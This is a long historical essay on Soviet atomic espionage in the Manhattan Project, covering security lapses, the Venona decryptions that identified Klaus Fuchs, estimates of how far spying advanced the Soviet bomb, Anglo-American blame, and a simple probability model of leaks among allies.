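The wartime alliance only partly explains why the spies got in, though the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy gave it as an obvious reason. Investigators knew from February 1943 that information from Berkeley was reaching the Soviets. As suspected cases increased that year, Groves placed undercover agents in offices, laboratories and plants, and the security force set up permanent surveillance squads.

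The alliance did give Soviet intelligence some practical help. The Soviet Union had a large staff in the United States, including diplomats, consuls and officials who handled American wartime aid, some of whom were intelligence officers. These officers could tell an American communist that Washington was delaying victory over Germany by holding back information.

Investigators could watch these officials, but at Los Alamos the Soviets put a courier between the official and the source. Wellerstein explains that weapons scientists and Soviet officials were both under observation, and that they would have had to meet each other if there had been no one like Harry Gold. Gold, a chubby, forgettable man, belonged to neither group.

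Dombey (2010), in *A review of Atomic the First War of Physics*, reprints the arrangements for Gold's first meeting with Fuchs, which survive in Soviet files. From January 1944, Fuchs was to be at the door of a settlement house in lower Manhattan at four o'clock on the first and third Saturdays of the month, carrying a green book and a tennis ball. Gold would wear gloves and carry a third glove. To catch them, an investigator first needed a reason to follow one of them. In Chicago, by contrast, the GRU officer Arthur Adams met his contacts himself, and the FBI followed him to them.

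Soviet intelligence also practised compartmentalisation. The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo probably never knew of one another's spying (if Pontecorvo spied at all). If so, none could have betrayed the others under questioning.

### Speed and the FBI

According to the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, the greatest single cause of the lapses was probably the pressure of war on a three-nation partnership. The project had to hire tens of thousands of people quickly and could not wait for exhaustive checks. That urgency was a good reason to let people start work after a shallow check, but it hardly excuses never checking them again.

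Fuchs was the kind of recent arrival from abroad whom the MED often investigated further. He worked on the project for about twenty months before the war ended, which was enough time to look into him, but the MED had accepted Britain's assurance instead.

The FBI might have done better, since it was already watching communists and Soviet officials, but its agreement with the Army kept it away from the project's staff unless the Army asked. The harm this division did is easier to show than any distrust behind it. In the Nuclear Museum's *General Leslie Groves's Interview*, recorded in 1965, Groves recalled "a lot of friction between the various agencies", including the FBI, but he was talking about gathering intelligence abroad. At home, the MED's field teams could draw on FBI information, and the Chicago laboratory quickly dismissed people the bureau had exposed. The two organisations could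 evidently cooperate once they had a suspect, but each left it to the other to identify Fuchs as one.

Groves was angrier about the Army's plan to break up its central counterintelligence files at the end of 1943. He complained that a suspect who moved from New York to Baltimore would start again "with a clean sheet". He blamed Eleanor Roosevelt, the president's wife, who he had heard wanted to protect people with communist records. The National Counterintelligence Center gives a more believable explanation, that the War Department wanted to economise at home and put more effort into counterintelligence overseas. Groves responded by picking nearly 200 men for a force of his own. Many of the officers were young lawyers, and the enlisted men included former detectives and insurance investigators. Better files would still not have helped with Fuchs, because the Army had collected nothing on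 him.

### Trusted and well behaved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that a major atomic spy needed scientific training, access to critical information and a willingness to betray his country. Compartmentalisation limited access, but it could not show which of the people who still had access were willing to spy. The MED gave people at the centre of the project access to nearly everything because their work required it.

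Soviet intelligence therefore had good reason to ignore the ordinary workers and concentrate on a few insiders, and the committee believed the Soviets had done so.

The MED assigned agents as bodyguards to some of its best-informed people. They accompanied Oppenheimer, Ernest Lawrence, Arthur Compton and Enrico Fermi almost continuously, and other scientists from time to time. But no reliable evidence has shown any of these four men to be a spy. Among the actual spies, Fuchs was less prominent and Hall was a teenager.

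Good behaviour was misleading too. Fuchs and Pontecorvo were both known for obeying the security rules. They guarded their language around people without clearances and discreetly avoided talking about politics. The MED took corrective action over more than 1,200 violations of the rules for handling classified material. This was a sensible way to find careless employees, but a spy with legitimate access had good reason to be careful, because a violation might start an investigation. Fuchs could also pass on secrets without mishandling a document, by writing down what he knew.

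In his confession Fuchs described dividing his mind into two compartments. In one he could have friends and be the kind of man he wanted to be, while the other would step in if he neared the "danger point". He called this "a controlled schizophrenia". If that is accurate, his friendliness was partly genuine, which would have made it more convincing.

### Gouzenko

The first big break came in September 1945, when Igor Gouzenko, a cipher clerk in Ottawa, defected after Moscow recalled him. His papers exposed May and a wide GRU network in Canada, but May was the only member who had supplied atomic secrets.

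Gouzenko's papers did not expose Fuchs. Fuchs had worked for the NKGB, the GRU's rival, since he left for America, so a GRU clerk in Ottawa was unlikely to have information about him. The National Counterintelligence Center states that the project's security agents learned of the Los Alamos espionage in late summer 1945. This is hard to believe, because Fuchs stayed at the laboratory until June 1946 and nobody arrested him or Greenglass until 1950.

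Dombey writes that Gouzenko's defection and some early progress on Soviet cables led to a review of the people who had worked on the bomb, particularly the refugees. In January 1947 the British security services told the Home Office that they would investigate Fuchs and Rudolf Peierls and open their mail, because "Both are Germans of the refugee type". They were right to suspect Fuchs, but their reason applied equally to Peierls, who was innocent. The surveillance found nothing on either man.

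In February 1947, Bernard Baruch, who had represented the United States in United Nations talks on controlling atomic energy, reportedly told Congress that Soviet delegates had used phrases and asked questions that could only have come from secret information. This was good evidence of a leak, but it did not help identify the source.

### Venona, from cable to name

The evidence that identified Fuchs was in cables sent in 1944. On 1 February 1943, the US Army's Signal Intelligence Service began a small, secret programme to examine Soviet messages, according to *The Venona Story*, a booklet from the National Security Agency (NSA), the codebreaking service that later ran the programme.

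A Soviet clerk encrypted each message in two steps. He replaced its words with numbers from a codebook, then added random numbers from a *one-time pad*, a set of pages that only the sender and receiver were supposed to have. Nobody can break such a message if the clerk uses each page once and then destroys it. But Coldspur's *Inkblots and Bullet Holes* recounts that Soviet intelligence reused some pages. When two messages share a page, a codebreaker can subtract one from the other to cancel out the random numbers. That leaves only the difference between two sets of codebook numbers, which codebreakers can attack.

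They then had to work out what the codebook numbers meant. Meredith Gardner, a linguist at Arlington Hall, the Army's codebreaking centre in Virginia, did much of this work. NSA (1995), an internal history that was once top secret, dates the breakthrough to December 1946. In 1948 Gardner asked the FBI for copies of Russian commercial messages from 1944. The copies helped him make major progress with the code, and the Atomic Heritage Foundation quotes Robert Lamphere, the FBI agent who worked with him, as saying that two weeks later Gardner was more excited than he had ever seen him.

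A readable cable usually identified a person only by a cover name. Gardner apparently passed a translation to Lamphere once it was about 60 per cent complete. Lamphere looked for someone who matched the details, and what he found helped Gardner fill in more of the text. By June 1950 Lamphere had firm or tentative identifications for 64 cover names and none for another 206.

The first important clue to Fuchs was a cable of 15 June 1944, which reported that a source called "Rest" had supplied a paper numbered MSN-12. British scientists in New York had written the MSN papers on gaseous diffusion, and Fuchs wrote number 12. This did not prove that he was "Rest", because a colleague could have passed on his paper. Peierls was an obvious alternative because he knew the same work as Fuchs and his wife was Russian.

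Soviet intelligence changed Fuchs's codename from "Rest" to "Charles" in October 1944. The cable of 16 November placed "Charles" at Los Alamos and mentioned that he had flown to Chicago and telephoned his sister. Fuchs had made an official visit to Chicago late that year while Peierls stayed at Los Alamos. The mention of his sister, whom no American official had asked about in 1943, also helped to identify him. The NSA history dates the FBI's identification to 25 August 1949.

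The British authorities tapped both men's telephones anyway. When Peierls flew back from New York that October, police recorded his "shabby waterproof trench coat" and crepe-soled shoes. The authorities eventually decided that there was no substantial doubt about his loyalty.

### Why Hall never stood trial

The prosecutors could not use the Venona cables against Fuchs. The cables were secret, and Dombey says they were not admissible in British or American courts. The case depended entirely on Fuchs's confession to the British interrogator William Skardon. Gold also confessed, and Wellerstein thinks he told the FBI everything because he wanted the agents to like him. These confessions let the authorities prosecute Greenglass and the Rosenbergs without revealing Venona.

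In 1956 Alan Belmont, a senior FBI official, considered whether prosecutors could use the Venona cables. *Cables Coming in From the Cold*, an article in The Nation that is sceptical of how historians have used Venona, quotes his memorandum at length. Belmont did not know whether a court would admit the cables, because the defence would object that they were hearsay, meaning second-hand statements by people whom nobody could question in court. The texts were also full of gaps, and the codebreakers warned that they might radically revise almost any translation. The codebreakers would have to testify as expert witnesses, and Belmont did not want the Soviets to learn how much the codebreakers had read.

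Cover names could also mislead investigators. The FBI first decided that "Antenna" was Joseph Weichbrod, a New York communist who had studied at Cooper Union, worked for the Army Signal Corps and had a wife named Ethel. "Antenna" was actually Julius Rosenberg, whose wife was also named Ethel. In 1999, after Peierls had died, an article in *The Spectator* similarly misidentified him as "Fogel", a source who had supplied plans of an atomic plant. Dombey, who had known Peierls well, disputed this in print, and historians later identified "Fogel" as Russell McNutt of Kellex.

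There was much less doubt about Hall. The cable of 12 November 1944 gave his real name, described him as the 19-year-old son of a furrier and a Harvard graduate, and reported that he had handed over an account of Los Alamos. Soviet officers normally used a real name only when they first proposed a recruit, and the codebreakers seldom had that message. They had it for Hall, but it was secret, and a court might refuse to admit it. Hall did not confess when the FBI questioned him in 1951, and Gold had never been his courier, so the FBI could not prove its case in public.

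Keeping Venona secret may not have achieved much by then. William Weisband, a linguist at Arlington Hall who had worked for Soviet intelligence before he joined the Army, had access to the Russian work until about the end of 1948 or later. Kim Philby, the Soviet agent inside British intelligence, dealt directly with Gardner while posted to Washington. According to the NSA history, both men presumably told Moscow what they knew. Even so, an open trial would have revealed exactly which messages the Americans had read.

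On 22 August 1950, codebreakers at the Armed Forces Security Agency wrote in a top-secret progress review that all the major figures in the wartime atomic spy ring had been identified and were under arrest (AFSA, 1950). But Hall was still free, and the FBI did not yet know that McNutt, Koval and Seborer were spies.

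## How much did espionage speed up the Soviet bomb?

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after the United States. Most historians who have estimated how much time espionage saved put it at one to three years. These estimates are judgements that cannot be tested. The evidence is better on how the Soviets used the stolen papers. They learned a great deal from espionage about what to build, but it helped them much less in producing the plutonium.

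### Kurchatov's secret reading

Igor Kurchatov, the physicist who directed the Soviet project's scientific work from 1943, was the most important reader of the intelligence. During the war he had only about twenty physicists, according to the Atomic Heritage Foundation. Carnegie Quarterly's *Stalin & the Bomb* (1995), an article about David Holloway's history of the Soviet project, quotes him as telling a senior official that intelligence had let him bypass "many very labor-intensive phases" of the problem.

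Kurchatov could not tell his colleagues where his ideas came from. He suggested promising lines of research in meetings and seminars, and his colleagues did the work themselves. Their results therefore tested the stolen information, although the colleagues did not know it existed.

This secrecy makes the veterans' memories hard to use as evidence. *Trinity at Dubna* (Reed and Kramish, 1996) describes a reunion near Moscow where speakers repeatedly said they had worked without foreign intelligence. Reed and Kramish, who had both worked on nuclear weapons in America, ask how the speakers could have known. The intelligence went to one or two people, who then looked like geniuses to their subordinates because they always guessed right.

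*The Khariton version* (Khariton and Smirnov, 1993) rejects the claim that Soviet intelligence, rather than Soviet physicists, produced the first Soviet bomb. Yuli Khariton deserves more attention than most veterans because he was the scientific director of the weapons laboratory. He had an interest in defending his scientists, but he acknowledged elsewhere that intelligence had saved them time.

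Some of the papers changed the direction of Soviet research. Early Soviet work on separating uranium had focused on centrifuges, which spin a gas so that its heavier molecules move outwards. In an assessment quoted by the Russian state news agency TASS, Kurchatov wrote that Soviet scientists had thought gaseous diffusion practically useless for heavy elements and had not expected the West to choose it. In the first half of 1943, intelligence officers also delivered detailed information on plutonium, which soon became the preferred material for the early Soviet weapons.

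Kurchatov did not take foreign information on trust. In December 1945 he evaluated an interview that the Soviets had obtained with the Danish physicist Niels Bohr, which was a foreign source but not stolen material (Kurchatov, 1945). He recorded that Isaak Kikoin, the physicist who had asked about American methods of obtaining uranium-235, was completely satisfied with Bohr's answer. He also wanted Lev Landau and two other theorists to analyse Bohr's remark about how effectively a bomb used its uranium.

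### Why the Soviets copied the American bomb

For most of the war Soviet leaders did little with the intelligence they had, partly because Beria, the secret police chief, still suspected a trick. On 29 September 1944 Kurchatov wrote directly to Beria to ask for more resources, because the project was short of uranium. Fuchs later warned that the Americans planned to test a bomb around 10 July 1945 and use it on Japan if it worked, but even this created little urgency in Moscow.

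Hiroshima led Stalin to make the bomb the country's first priority on 20 August 1945, with Beria in charge. Stalin told Kurchatov, "Ask for whatever you like." According to the Atomic Heritage Foundation, he wanted a bomb by 1948. Atomic Archive's *The Soviet Program Takes Root* records that in October Beria received a detailed plan of the plutonium implosion bomb for Soviet scientists to duplicate.

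Stalin wanted to follow the American route because he thought it would be the fastest and most reliable. A bomb of the American design had already destroyed Nagasaki, so the Soviet designers knew it could work. They also had strong reason to avoid experiments, since they expected to be executed if the first test failed. They resented having to copy, and could already design something better. Their own design, tested in September 1951, had half the diameter of the copy, two-thirds of its weight and twice its explosive power.

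Moscow also had to judge whether the plan was genuine. If it had relied on Fuchs alone, it would have had to consider whether the FBI had discovered him and was using him to pass on a design with a hidden flaw. Theodore Hall's independent description made this much less likely, because the Americans would have had to control both men and give them false accounts that agreed in detail. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, an essay that draws on the main histories of the Soviet bomb, treats this reassurance as one of the most valuable things the spies provided.

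The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, which did not know about Hall, thought David Greenglass had helped corroborate Fuchs. Greenglass was a weaker check than Hall. When a Soviet official in New York asked him for a mathematical formula for the explosive lenses, he could not supply it. Harry Gold collected papers from both Fuchs and Greenglass on one trip west and offered to see Greenglass again on the next, but Gold's Soviet superior told him it was not worth the trouble.

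Fuchs and Hall were both describing what Los Alamos was building, so if the laboratory had made a mistake, both might have repeated it. Their agreement therefore could not prove that a Soviet copy would explode. The Americans removed the doubt about the design by exploding the bomb, but Soviet designers still had to measure how fast their own explosives detonated and how plutonium behaved under pressure.

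### Ore, reactors and prisoners

The implosion design was especially valuable to a country with little good uranium ore. According to the historian Michael Gordin in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, ore was so scarce because an Allied purchasing body, the Combined Development Trust, controlled 97 per cent of the world's known uranium, mostly from the Belgian Congo. Groves kept this so secret that most people forecasting a Soviet bomb did not know about it.

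*Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* follows Gordin in arguing that the Soviets' poor ore was good enough for making plutonium in a reactor, whereas extracting enough uranium-235 from it would have been slower and more expensive. But plutonium could not be used in a bomb until somebody had solved implosion. Implosion also reduced the amount of material needed, because the mass required for a chain reaction falls with the square of its density. Doubling the metal's density cuts the amount needed to a quarter. Western governments had tried to delay a Soviet bomb by buying up ore, and the spies weakened that policy by giving away the design that made it easier to build a bomb without that ore.

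Spies could not supply the uranium the Soviets needed for a bomb. The Soviet Union had about five tonnes in 1945, and at the end of the war it found another 45 tonnes in eastern Germany. This allowed Kurchatov to start work on his first experimental reactor at once, which Reed and Kramish report saved perhaps a year. Good intelligence led the Soviets to the stockpile, but the gain did not depend on anyone inside the Manhattan Project. Some historians think the atomic spies saved the Soviets no more time than this find did.

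The Soviets then had to find their own ore. More than 250 survey teams searched the country, and some 63,000 people were soon working on uranium mining. A review of Holloway's book in The New York Review of Books describes how prisoners mined deposits in Central Asia and few ever went free. Captured German specialists also helped. According to Pavel Oleynikov, who worked in the Russian nuclear programme, the Soviet Union could have built a bomb without the Germans, but they sped up the work (cited in The Moscow Times, 2019).

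The production reactor at Mayak, in the Urals, required 150 tonnes of uranium and the labour of 45,000 workers and uncounted thousands of prisoners. Soviet intelligence helped by warning Kurchatov about xenon, a by-product of fission that absorbs neutrons and can shut a reactor down. It helped much less with the chemical plant that extracted the plutonium. The process was supposed to purify the plutonium by a factor of a million but achieved only 860, and the chemists had to develop it again from the beginning.

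Liya Sokhina, who went to Mayak straight from university, recalled collecting plutonium dust from the rafters with a broom, without a mask or gloves. Vladimir Barkovsky, who handled technical intelligence in London during the war, admitted that practical skills of this kind were virtually impossible to steal. He had reason to exaggerate what spies could do, which makes his admission somewhat more credible.

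### What America published itself

The Soviet Union also learned a good deal from America without espionage. On 11 August 1945, five days after the first bomb fell on Japan, the US government published an official account by the physicist Henry Smyth, now called the Smyth Report. It described the scale of the project and the methods the Americans had tried, but omitted important technical details. Groves authorised it partly to show former staff what they were allowed to discuss. Officials also thought the Soviets could find out most of its contents anyway.

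By the end of the year Soviet publishers had printed tens of thousands of copies of a Russian translation of the report, which became a textbook for the project's scientists. Gordin's *Red Cloud at Dawn*, quoted in *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, calls the report "a primer in nuclear engineering" for the thousands of people drafted into the work. Beria would never have allowed these people to read the spies' papers. Groves thought the advanced technical secrets were what mattered, while his critics thought a general outline would save a rival more time. Gordin sides mostly with the critics.

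Any estimate of the time espionage saved therefore has to exclude what the Soviets could have learned from the published Smyth Report. Beyond that, the spies mainly provided the bomb design, technical details that the report left out, and an early start. Kurchatov knew about the plutonium route more than two years before the Americans published it, but much of that lead was wasted because Stalin did not give him the resources to use it until after the report came out.

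### Estimates of the time saved

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy concluded in 1951 that Fuchs, Pontecorvo, May and Greenglass had advanced the Soviet programme by at least eighteen months. Its staff reasoned that the American project would have been at least that much further ahead if the United States had known early in the war what the Soviet Union had learned through espionage by the end of 1945.

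This is a fair way to judge how valuable the information was, but a poor way to measure what the Soviet Union gained from it. The Americans could have used it at once, whereas the Soviets still had to find uranium and build an industry. The staff also had no Soviet records. Pontecorvo could not have helped with the 1949 test unless he was spying before he fled in 1950, which nobody has proved.

William Laurence, the science reporter of the New York Times, gave a much larger estimate. He wrote that scientists at Los Alamos thought Fuchs had sped up the Soviet bomb by at least a year. Without offering a calculation, he said he was convinced it was at least three years and possibly as many as ten.

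One could also compare the date of the test with American forecasts. In late 1945 Groves told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz predicted in 1946 that it would take five years. In September 1948 the CIA thought the most probable date was mid-1953.

Gordin shows why these forecasts are a bad way to measure how much espionage sped up the Soviet bomb. Some forecasters meant a first test and others a usable stockpile, and many kept saying "five years" as the years passed. Groves was right about the obstacles but did not foresee how ruthlessly Stalin would force an impoverished country to overcome them. The gap between the forecasts and the actual date therefore reflects American mistakes about the Soviet Union as well as any effect of the spies.

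In *British and American counter-intelligence and the atom spies, 1941-1950*, Gibbs estimates that espionage sped up the Soviet bomb by a year or more. His dissertation is mainly about how Britain and the United States gave the spies security clearance and later hunted them, so the estimate is a historian's judgement rather than the result of a model of the Soviet programme.

Holloway had the advantage of Soviet archives and interviews with people who had built the bomb. He wrote that "the best estimates" suggest the Soviet Union could have had one by 1951 or 1952 without intelligence about the American bomb. Taken literally, those dates imply that espionage saved between about sixteen months and a little over three years, which is compatible with the committee's minimum.

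Holloway bases his case on the strength of Soviet science. Soviet physicists had made good progress towards a chain reaction before the German invasion in 1941. Shamberg (2001), in *The Soviet Atomic Bomb*, notes that a Leningrad institute had built Europe's first cyclotron, a machine for accelerating particles. The physicists' expertise would have let them build a bomb unaided, and it also let them understand what Fuchs sent. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* calls Holloway's figure a subjective guess but gives it some weight because he knew the programme well.

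Gordin argues that espionage may not have saved the Soviets any time, because they rechecked the spies' data so laboriously, although he accepts that they "surely saved much uncertainty". The essay replies that checking a design is normally easier than inventing one. That is true, but the Soviets were also waiting for things other than the design.

Mayak did not have enough plutonium for a bomb until the end of June 1949, and the test followed two months later. The stolen design could have brought the test forward only if Soviet designers working alone would have finished after the plutonium was ready. They might well have, since implosion was difficult. Their own design was not tested until September 1951, which falls within Holloway's range, but by then they had learned from building the stolen one. Intelligence about reactors and plutonium is more likely to have sped up plutonium production,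 which set the earliest possible date for the test.

Reed and Kramish note that the Soviets took 32 months to get from their first chain reaction to their first bomb, compared with 31 months for the Americans. Espionage did not get the Soviets through this stage faster than the Americans, though it may have helped a much poorer country keep the same pace.

The evidence suggests that espionage most likely saved the Soviet Union one or two years, though three is quite possible. It could have saved ten only if Soviet physicists had been far less able than their later weapons showed. Even if espionage saved almost no time, the stolen design let Stalin spend heavily on plutonium knowing that a bomb made from it would work.

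### Did the spies help to start the Korean War?

Getting the bomb a year or two earlier could have mattered a great deal if it affected Stalin's decision to back North Korea's invasion of the South in June 1950. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, relying on the historians Haynes, Klehr and Vassiliev, argues that without the spies Stalin would have had no bomb in 1950, and the war might have come later or not at all. He turned down Kim Il Sung, the North Korean leader, in 1948 because he feared American intervention. In 1950 he agreed, partly because he believed that Soviet nuclear weapons would deter the Americans.

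The timing suggests a link between the bomb and the invasion of South Korea, but the bomb gave Stalin little reason for confidence. The Soviet weapons factory was finished only in December 1951, eighteen months after the invasion, when Khariton accepted its first three bombs. Carnegie Quarterly reports Holloway's finding that Stalin did not behave as if the 1949 test had made his country secure. The Soviet government kept the test secret and issued misleading statements when the Americans announced it.

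Stalin had already risked blockading Berlin in 1948, when only the Americans had the bomb, and thanks to Fuchs he knew how few weapons they had. The communist victory in China in 1949 had also changed the situation in Asia by the time he approved Kim's plan. The bomb may have made Stalin bolder, but the argument holds only if the bomb was decisive and espionage brought the test forward by at least ten months.

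## Was the British Mission the weakest link?

The British Mission was only partly the weakest link. Klaus Fuchs did more damage than any other known source, and he entered Los Alamos on a British assurance that no American had checked. But Americans at the same laboratory also passed bomb secrets to the Soviets, so the project would still have leaked without the British.

| Source | Who cleared them | Where they worked | What they passed on | What exposed them |
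|---|---|---|---|---|
| Klaus Fuchs | Britain | New York, Los Alamos, Harwell | Gaseous diffusion, implosion design, later British work | Venona, then his confession |
| Alan Nunn May | Britain | Cambridge, Montreal, visits to Chicago | Uranium samples, reports on reactors | Gouzenko's papers |
| Bruno Pontecorvo | Britain | Montreal, Chalk River, Harwell | Nothing proven before 1950 | His flight to the Soviet Union |
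| Engelbert Broda | Britain | Cambridge | British atomic research | Notes from KGB files |
| Melita Norwood | Her British employer trusted her | A metals association in London | Papers on uranium and other metals | Mitrokhin's notes |
| John Cairncross | British civil service | A minister's office in London | Probably the 1941 bomb papers | KGB files, for the atomic papers |
| Donald Maclean | British diplomatic service | Embassy in Washington | Telegrams, perhaps committee papers | Venona |
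| Theodore Hall | United States | Los Alamos | Description of the plutonium bomb | Venona |
| David Greenglass | United States | Los Alamos | Sketches of the explosive lenses | Gold's confession |
| Oscar Seborer | United States | Oak Ridge, Los Alamos | Unknown | An FBI informant |
| George Koval | United States | Oak Ridge, Dayton | Polonium production | An FBI inquiry in the 1950s |
| Russell McNutt | Unclear | Kellex, New York | Plans for the K-25 plant | Notes from KGB files |

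Britain was responsible for seven of these twelve people, but only Fuchs belonged to the British Mission. May and Pontecorvo worked for the joint laboratory in Canada, Broda stayed in Cambridge, and the other three never worked in an atomic laboratory. At Los Alamos, historians have identified one spy from the British side and three from the American side.

### The case against Britain

The Joint Committee on Atomic Energy thought that Fuchs had done more damage than any other spy in the history of nations. It did not know about Hall when it wrote this, but Fuchs did more damage than Hall too. Both men described the plutonium bomb, but Fuchs had a theorist's grasp of the calculations and had already passed on the theory of the process that Oak Ridge was still using in 1951. He also went on spying at Harwell after Hall had lost his clearance.

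The British assurance about Fuchs rested on a doubtful clearance from 1941 and a hurried review. According to Nuclear Museum's *The Spy Who Changed the World*, an article about Mike Rossiter's biography of Fuchs, Groves insisted that Britain give a security clearance to the scientists it was sending, and MI5 then had one day to review Fuchs's case. Some of its officers, experts on communist infiltration, were deeply worried about him, but the project was urgent.

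The people who knew about Fuchs's politics were also in Britain. Hans Bethe told the FBI that Fuchs took no part in political talk at Bristol, but Bethe had spent only four months there. Recollections collected by Coldspur suggest that other colleagues could have told an investigator more. Max Born, his professor at Edinburgh, wrote that Fuchs never hid his communism and passionately took Russia's side against Finland when everyone else in the department sympathised with the Finns. Nevill Mott, who supervised him at Bristol, remembered him playing the prosecutor in a dramatised Soviet treason trial "with a cold venom". A physicist told the biologist Max Perutz that he and Fuchs had belonged to the same communist cell when they were students at Bristol.

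All these men spoke after learning that Fuchs was a spy, and hindsight tends to sharpen memories. Born had also said less early in the war, when his reference for Fuchs mentioned only the Social Democrats. Still, an MI5 officer could have visited Born and Mott far more easily than anyone in Washington could. A host country relies on its ally's assurance partly because the ally is better placed to make such inquiries.

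The 1951 study gave critics of Britain another argument, because all three scientists on its list of betrayers (Fuchs, May and Pontecorvo) had come through the British programme. The committee added that American defences had held since mid-1946, as far as anyone knew, while the British had suffered further breaches through Fuchs and Pontecorvo's disappearance. Pontecorvo's case is weak support for this argument, because nobody has shown that he spied before he fled.

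The British also had a higher rate of known spies at Los Alamos than the Americans, but this is weak evidence because it depends on one man. Of the nineteen British scientists who worked there, one, Fuchs, was a Soviet agent, while the three known American spies came from a far larger staff. If Chadwick had managed to keep Fuchs out of Los Alamos in the summer of 1944, the known British rate there would have been zero.

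### The case against the Americans

The National Counterintelligence Center rates Soviet espionage at Los Alamos as the most successful of the war, judged by how useful the information turned out to be. Los Alamos was the laboratory Groves guarded most closely. Hall, Greenglass and Seborer all entered it through American channels, so the US government could have questioned their neighbours without an ally's permission.

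Groves knew that American screening was incomplete. In November 1946, a few weeks before he handed over the programme, he wrote to David Lilienthal that the MED had sometimes lacked the time to investigate people fully before they started work. As a result, some people with unfavourable records had gained access to its secrets. MI5's one-day review of Fuchs was hasty, but so was much of the MED's screening of its own employees.

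The committee's list made the American side look better than it was, because it was a poor sample of the people who had spied. Fuchs, May and Greenglass had confessed and Pontecorvo had fled, so it was safe to name them in public. Hall had not confessed, and the best evidence against him was secret.

The Americans also chose not to ask about Fuchs. The committee explained this by saying that Britain was a sovereign nation. That explains why Groves could not demand to see MI5's files, but he could still ask the British questions and decide who entered an American laboratory. He had interviewed Joseph Rotblat and had quarrelled with a British official over background checks on other members of the Mission. He could have learned something about the assurance even if the British had refused to answer.

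Britain also did not decide how much Fuchs would see. Its mistake in clearing him would have done much less damage if Los Alamos had confined him to his own work, as the MED had in New York, although he would still have needed to understand implosion to work on its theory.

### Who blamed whom

Groves blamed London the day the news broke, saying that the British government had vouched for Fuchs. Three days later, J. Edgar Hoover, the director of the FBI, defended his bureau in a closed session of the Joint Committee. Senator Brien McMahon, the committee's chairman, summarised the testimony for reporters, and the Wanganui Chronicle, a New Zealand newspaper, reported his summary in *British Atomic Scientist Is Said To Have Given Russia Highly Secret Information* (1950). Hoover had apparently said that the project's authorities did not tell him at the time that Fuchs or a British mission was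 in the country working on the bomb.

The bureau's own records contradict this. The MED gave the bureau Fuchs's name in March 1944 and reported his move to Los Alamos that August. Hoover may have meant that nobody told him when the British arrived, which would be true, or McMahon may have simplified what he heard. Hoover pointed out, more accurately, that the FBI had not investigated the project's staff during the war because the Army had told it not to.

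McMahon judged the British too leniently, assuming they had not known about Fuchs's political background. A year later his committee reported that the British government had known of the Gestapo's accusation since 1941.

John Bricker, a Republican senator on the same committee, went much further than McMahon. He said he had always opposed using foreign scientists on atomic projects and that the arrest made him more certain he was right. Kassimeris and Price quote the remark, along with the historian Richard Aldrich's view that it was no coincidence that Senator Joseph McCarthy gave his first major speech on communist penetration within days of the arrest.

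American criticism became harder to sustain as the year went on. *What's the Context?* (2020), an article on the British government's history blog, says that knowing there were American spies too tempered the accusations against Britain. The public learned of them after the trial, when Harry Gold was arrested in May 1950 and Greenglass in June.

Prime Minister Clement Attlee called the affair "most deplorable and unfortunate" but told the House of Commons there was no evidence of wrongdoing by MI5, according to a BBC account reprinted in Macau Daily Times' *This day in history*. On 9 March an MP asked why the Americans had detected the leak and the British had not. Attlee replied that it would not be in the public interest to discuss either country's sources of intelligence (Hansard, 1950).

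American vetting had missed Fuchs as completely as British vetting had. Saying so would have helped Attlee a little, but he could not do it without revealing Venona, the project in which American codebreakers had found Fuchs by reading old Soviet cables.

Some of the argument was about party politics. On 13 March Sir Waldron Smithers asked Attlee to outlaw the Communist Party and then to seek the resignation of three ministers. Another MP, Blackburn, replied that a Conservative Minister of Supply had given Fuchs his first security appointment (Hansard, 13 March). The original decision did predate Attlee's government, but that government was in office for the whole of Fuchs's time at Harwell.

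Ministers also struggled to say what they had known. On 20 March, according to Hansard, an MP asked Attlee whether Canada had warned Britain about Fuchs during its 1946 spy inquiry, and Attlee answered "No, Sir". Lord Jowitt, the Lord Chancellor, told the House of Lords that certain press reports about the case were untrue, but had to correct himself the following week, on 5 April. He explained, also in Hansard, that Fuchs's name had appeared in a notebook belonging to a man whom the Canadian commission examined, and that Canada had promptly given Britain the notebook.

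Jowitt said the name had no special significance at the time because it was one in a long list. That is a reasonable defence of a busy service in 1946, and it makes Attlee's answer defensible too, since a name in somebody's notebook is not a warning. But the service also had the Gestapo's accusation on file, which weakens the defence because the two pieces of information were more suspicious together than apart. The FBI, too, had the notebook entry by September 1949.

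Coldspur makes a much harsher charge, that Percy Sillitoe, the head of MI5, and his colleague Dick White lied to Attlee about Fuchs's communism to protect the service. The post dates the lie to 1951, a year after Attlee defended MI5 in the Commons. The charge needs better support than one blogger's summary, but there is some reason to think Attlee was badly briefed. Perutz wrote in 1987 that Attlee had told the Commons there was no evidence that Fuchs had ever been a communist. If Attlee said that, he was wrong, because the government had had such evidence for nine years, even if it could not check it.

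Later writers have mostly criticised British security too. A reviewer in The New York Review of Books thought that only its "sloppiness" and the niceties of English law saved Fuchs from being executed, as the Rosenbergs were. "Sloppiness" is a less fair description of the decision in 1941, when MI5 raised concerns but the people who wanted Fuchs's physics prevailed, so the British at least knew they were taking a risk. The hurried review of 1943 and the failure to tell the Americans about any doubts are much harder to defend. But neither Groves nor Hoover explained why two American organisations had Fuchs's name and did not look into him.

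### The arithmetic of a shared secret

A simple model helps to show how much the weakest link matters. Suppose several partners hold the same secret, and partner 1 has a probability p1 of leaking it, partner 2 a probability p2, and so on up to pn. Suppose also that the risks are independent, meaning that a leak from one partner makes a leak from another neither more nor less likely. The secret stays safe only if every partner keeps it, so one multiplies together their chances of doing so. The chance of at least one leak is whatever remains:

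1 − (1 − p1)(1 − p2)...(1 − pn)

Suppose three partners have probabilities of 0.05, 0.10 and 0.40 of leaking a secret. These numbers are invented and do not stand for the United States, Canada and Britain. The chance that all three keep the secret is 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.60, or about 0.51, so the chance of at least one leak is about 0.49.

| Change | At least one leak | Two or more leaks |
|---|---|---|
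| None | 0.49 | 0.06 |
| Cut the worst partner's risk from 0.40 to 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.02 |
| Remove the best partner's risk entirely | 0.46 | 0.04 |
| Remove the worst partner's risk entirely | 0.15 | Under 0.01 |

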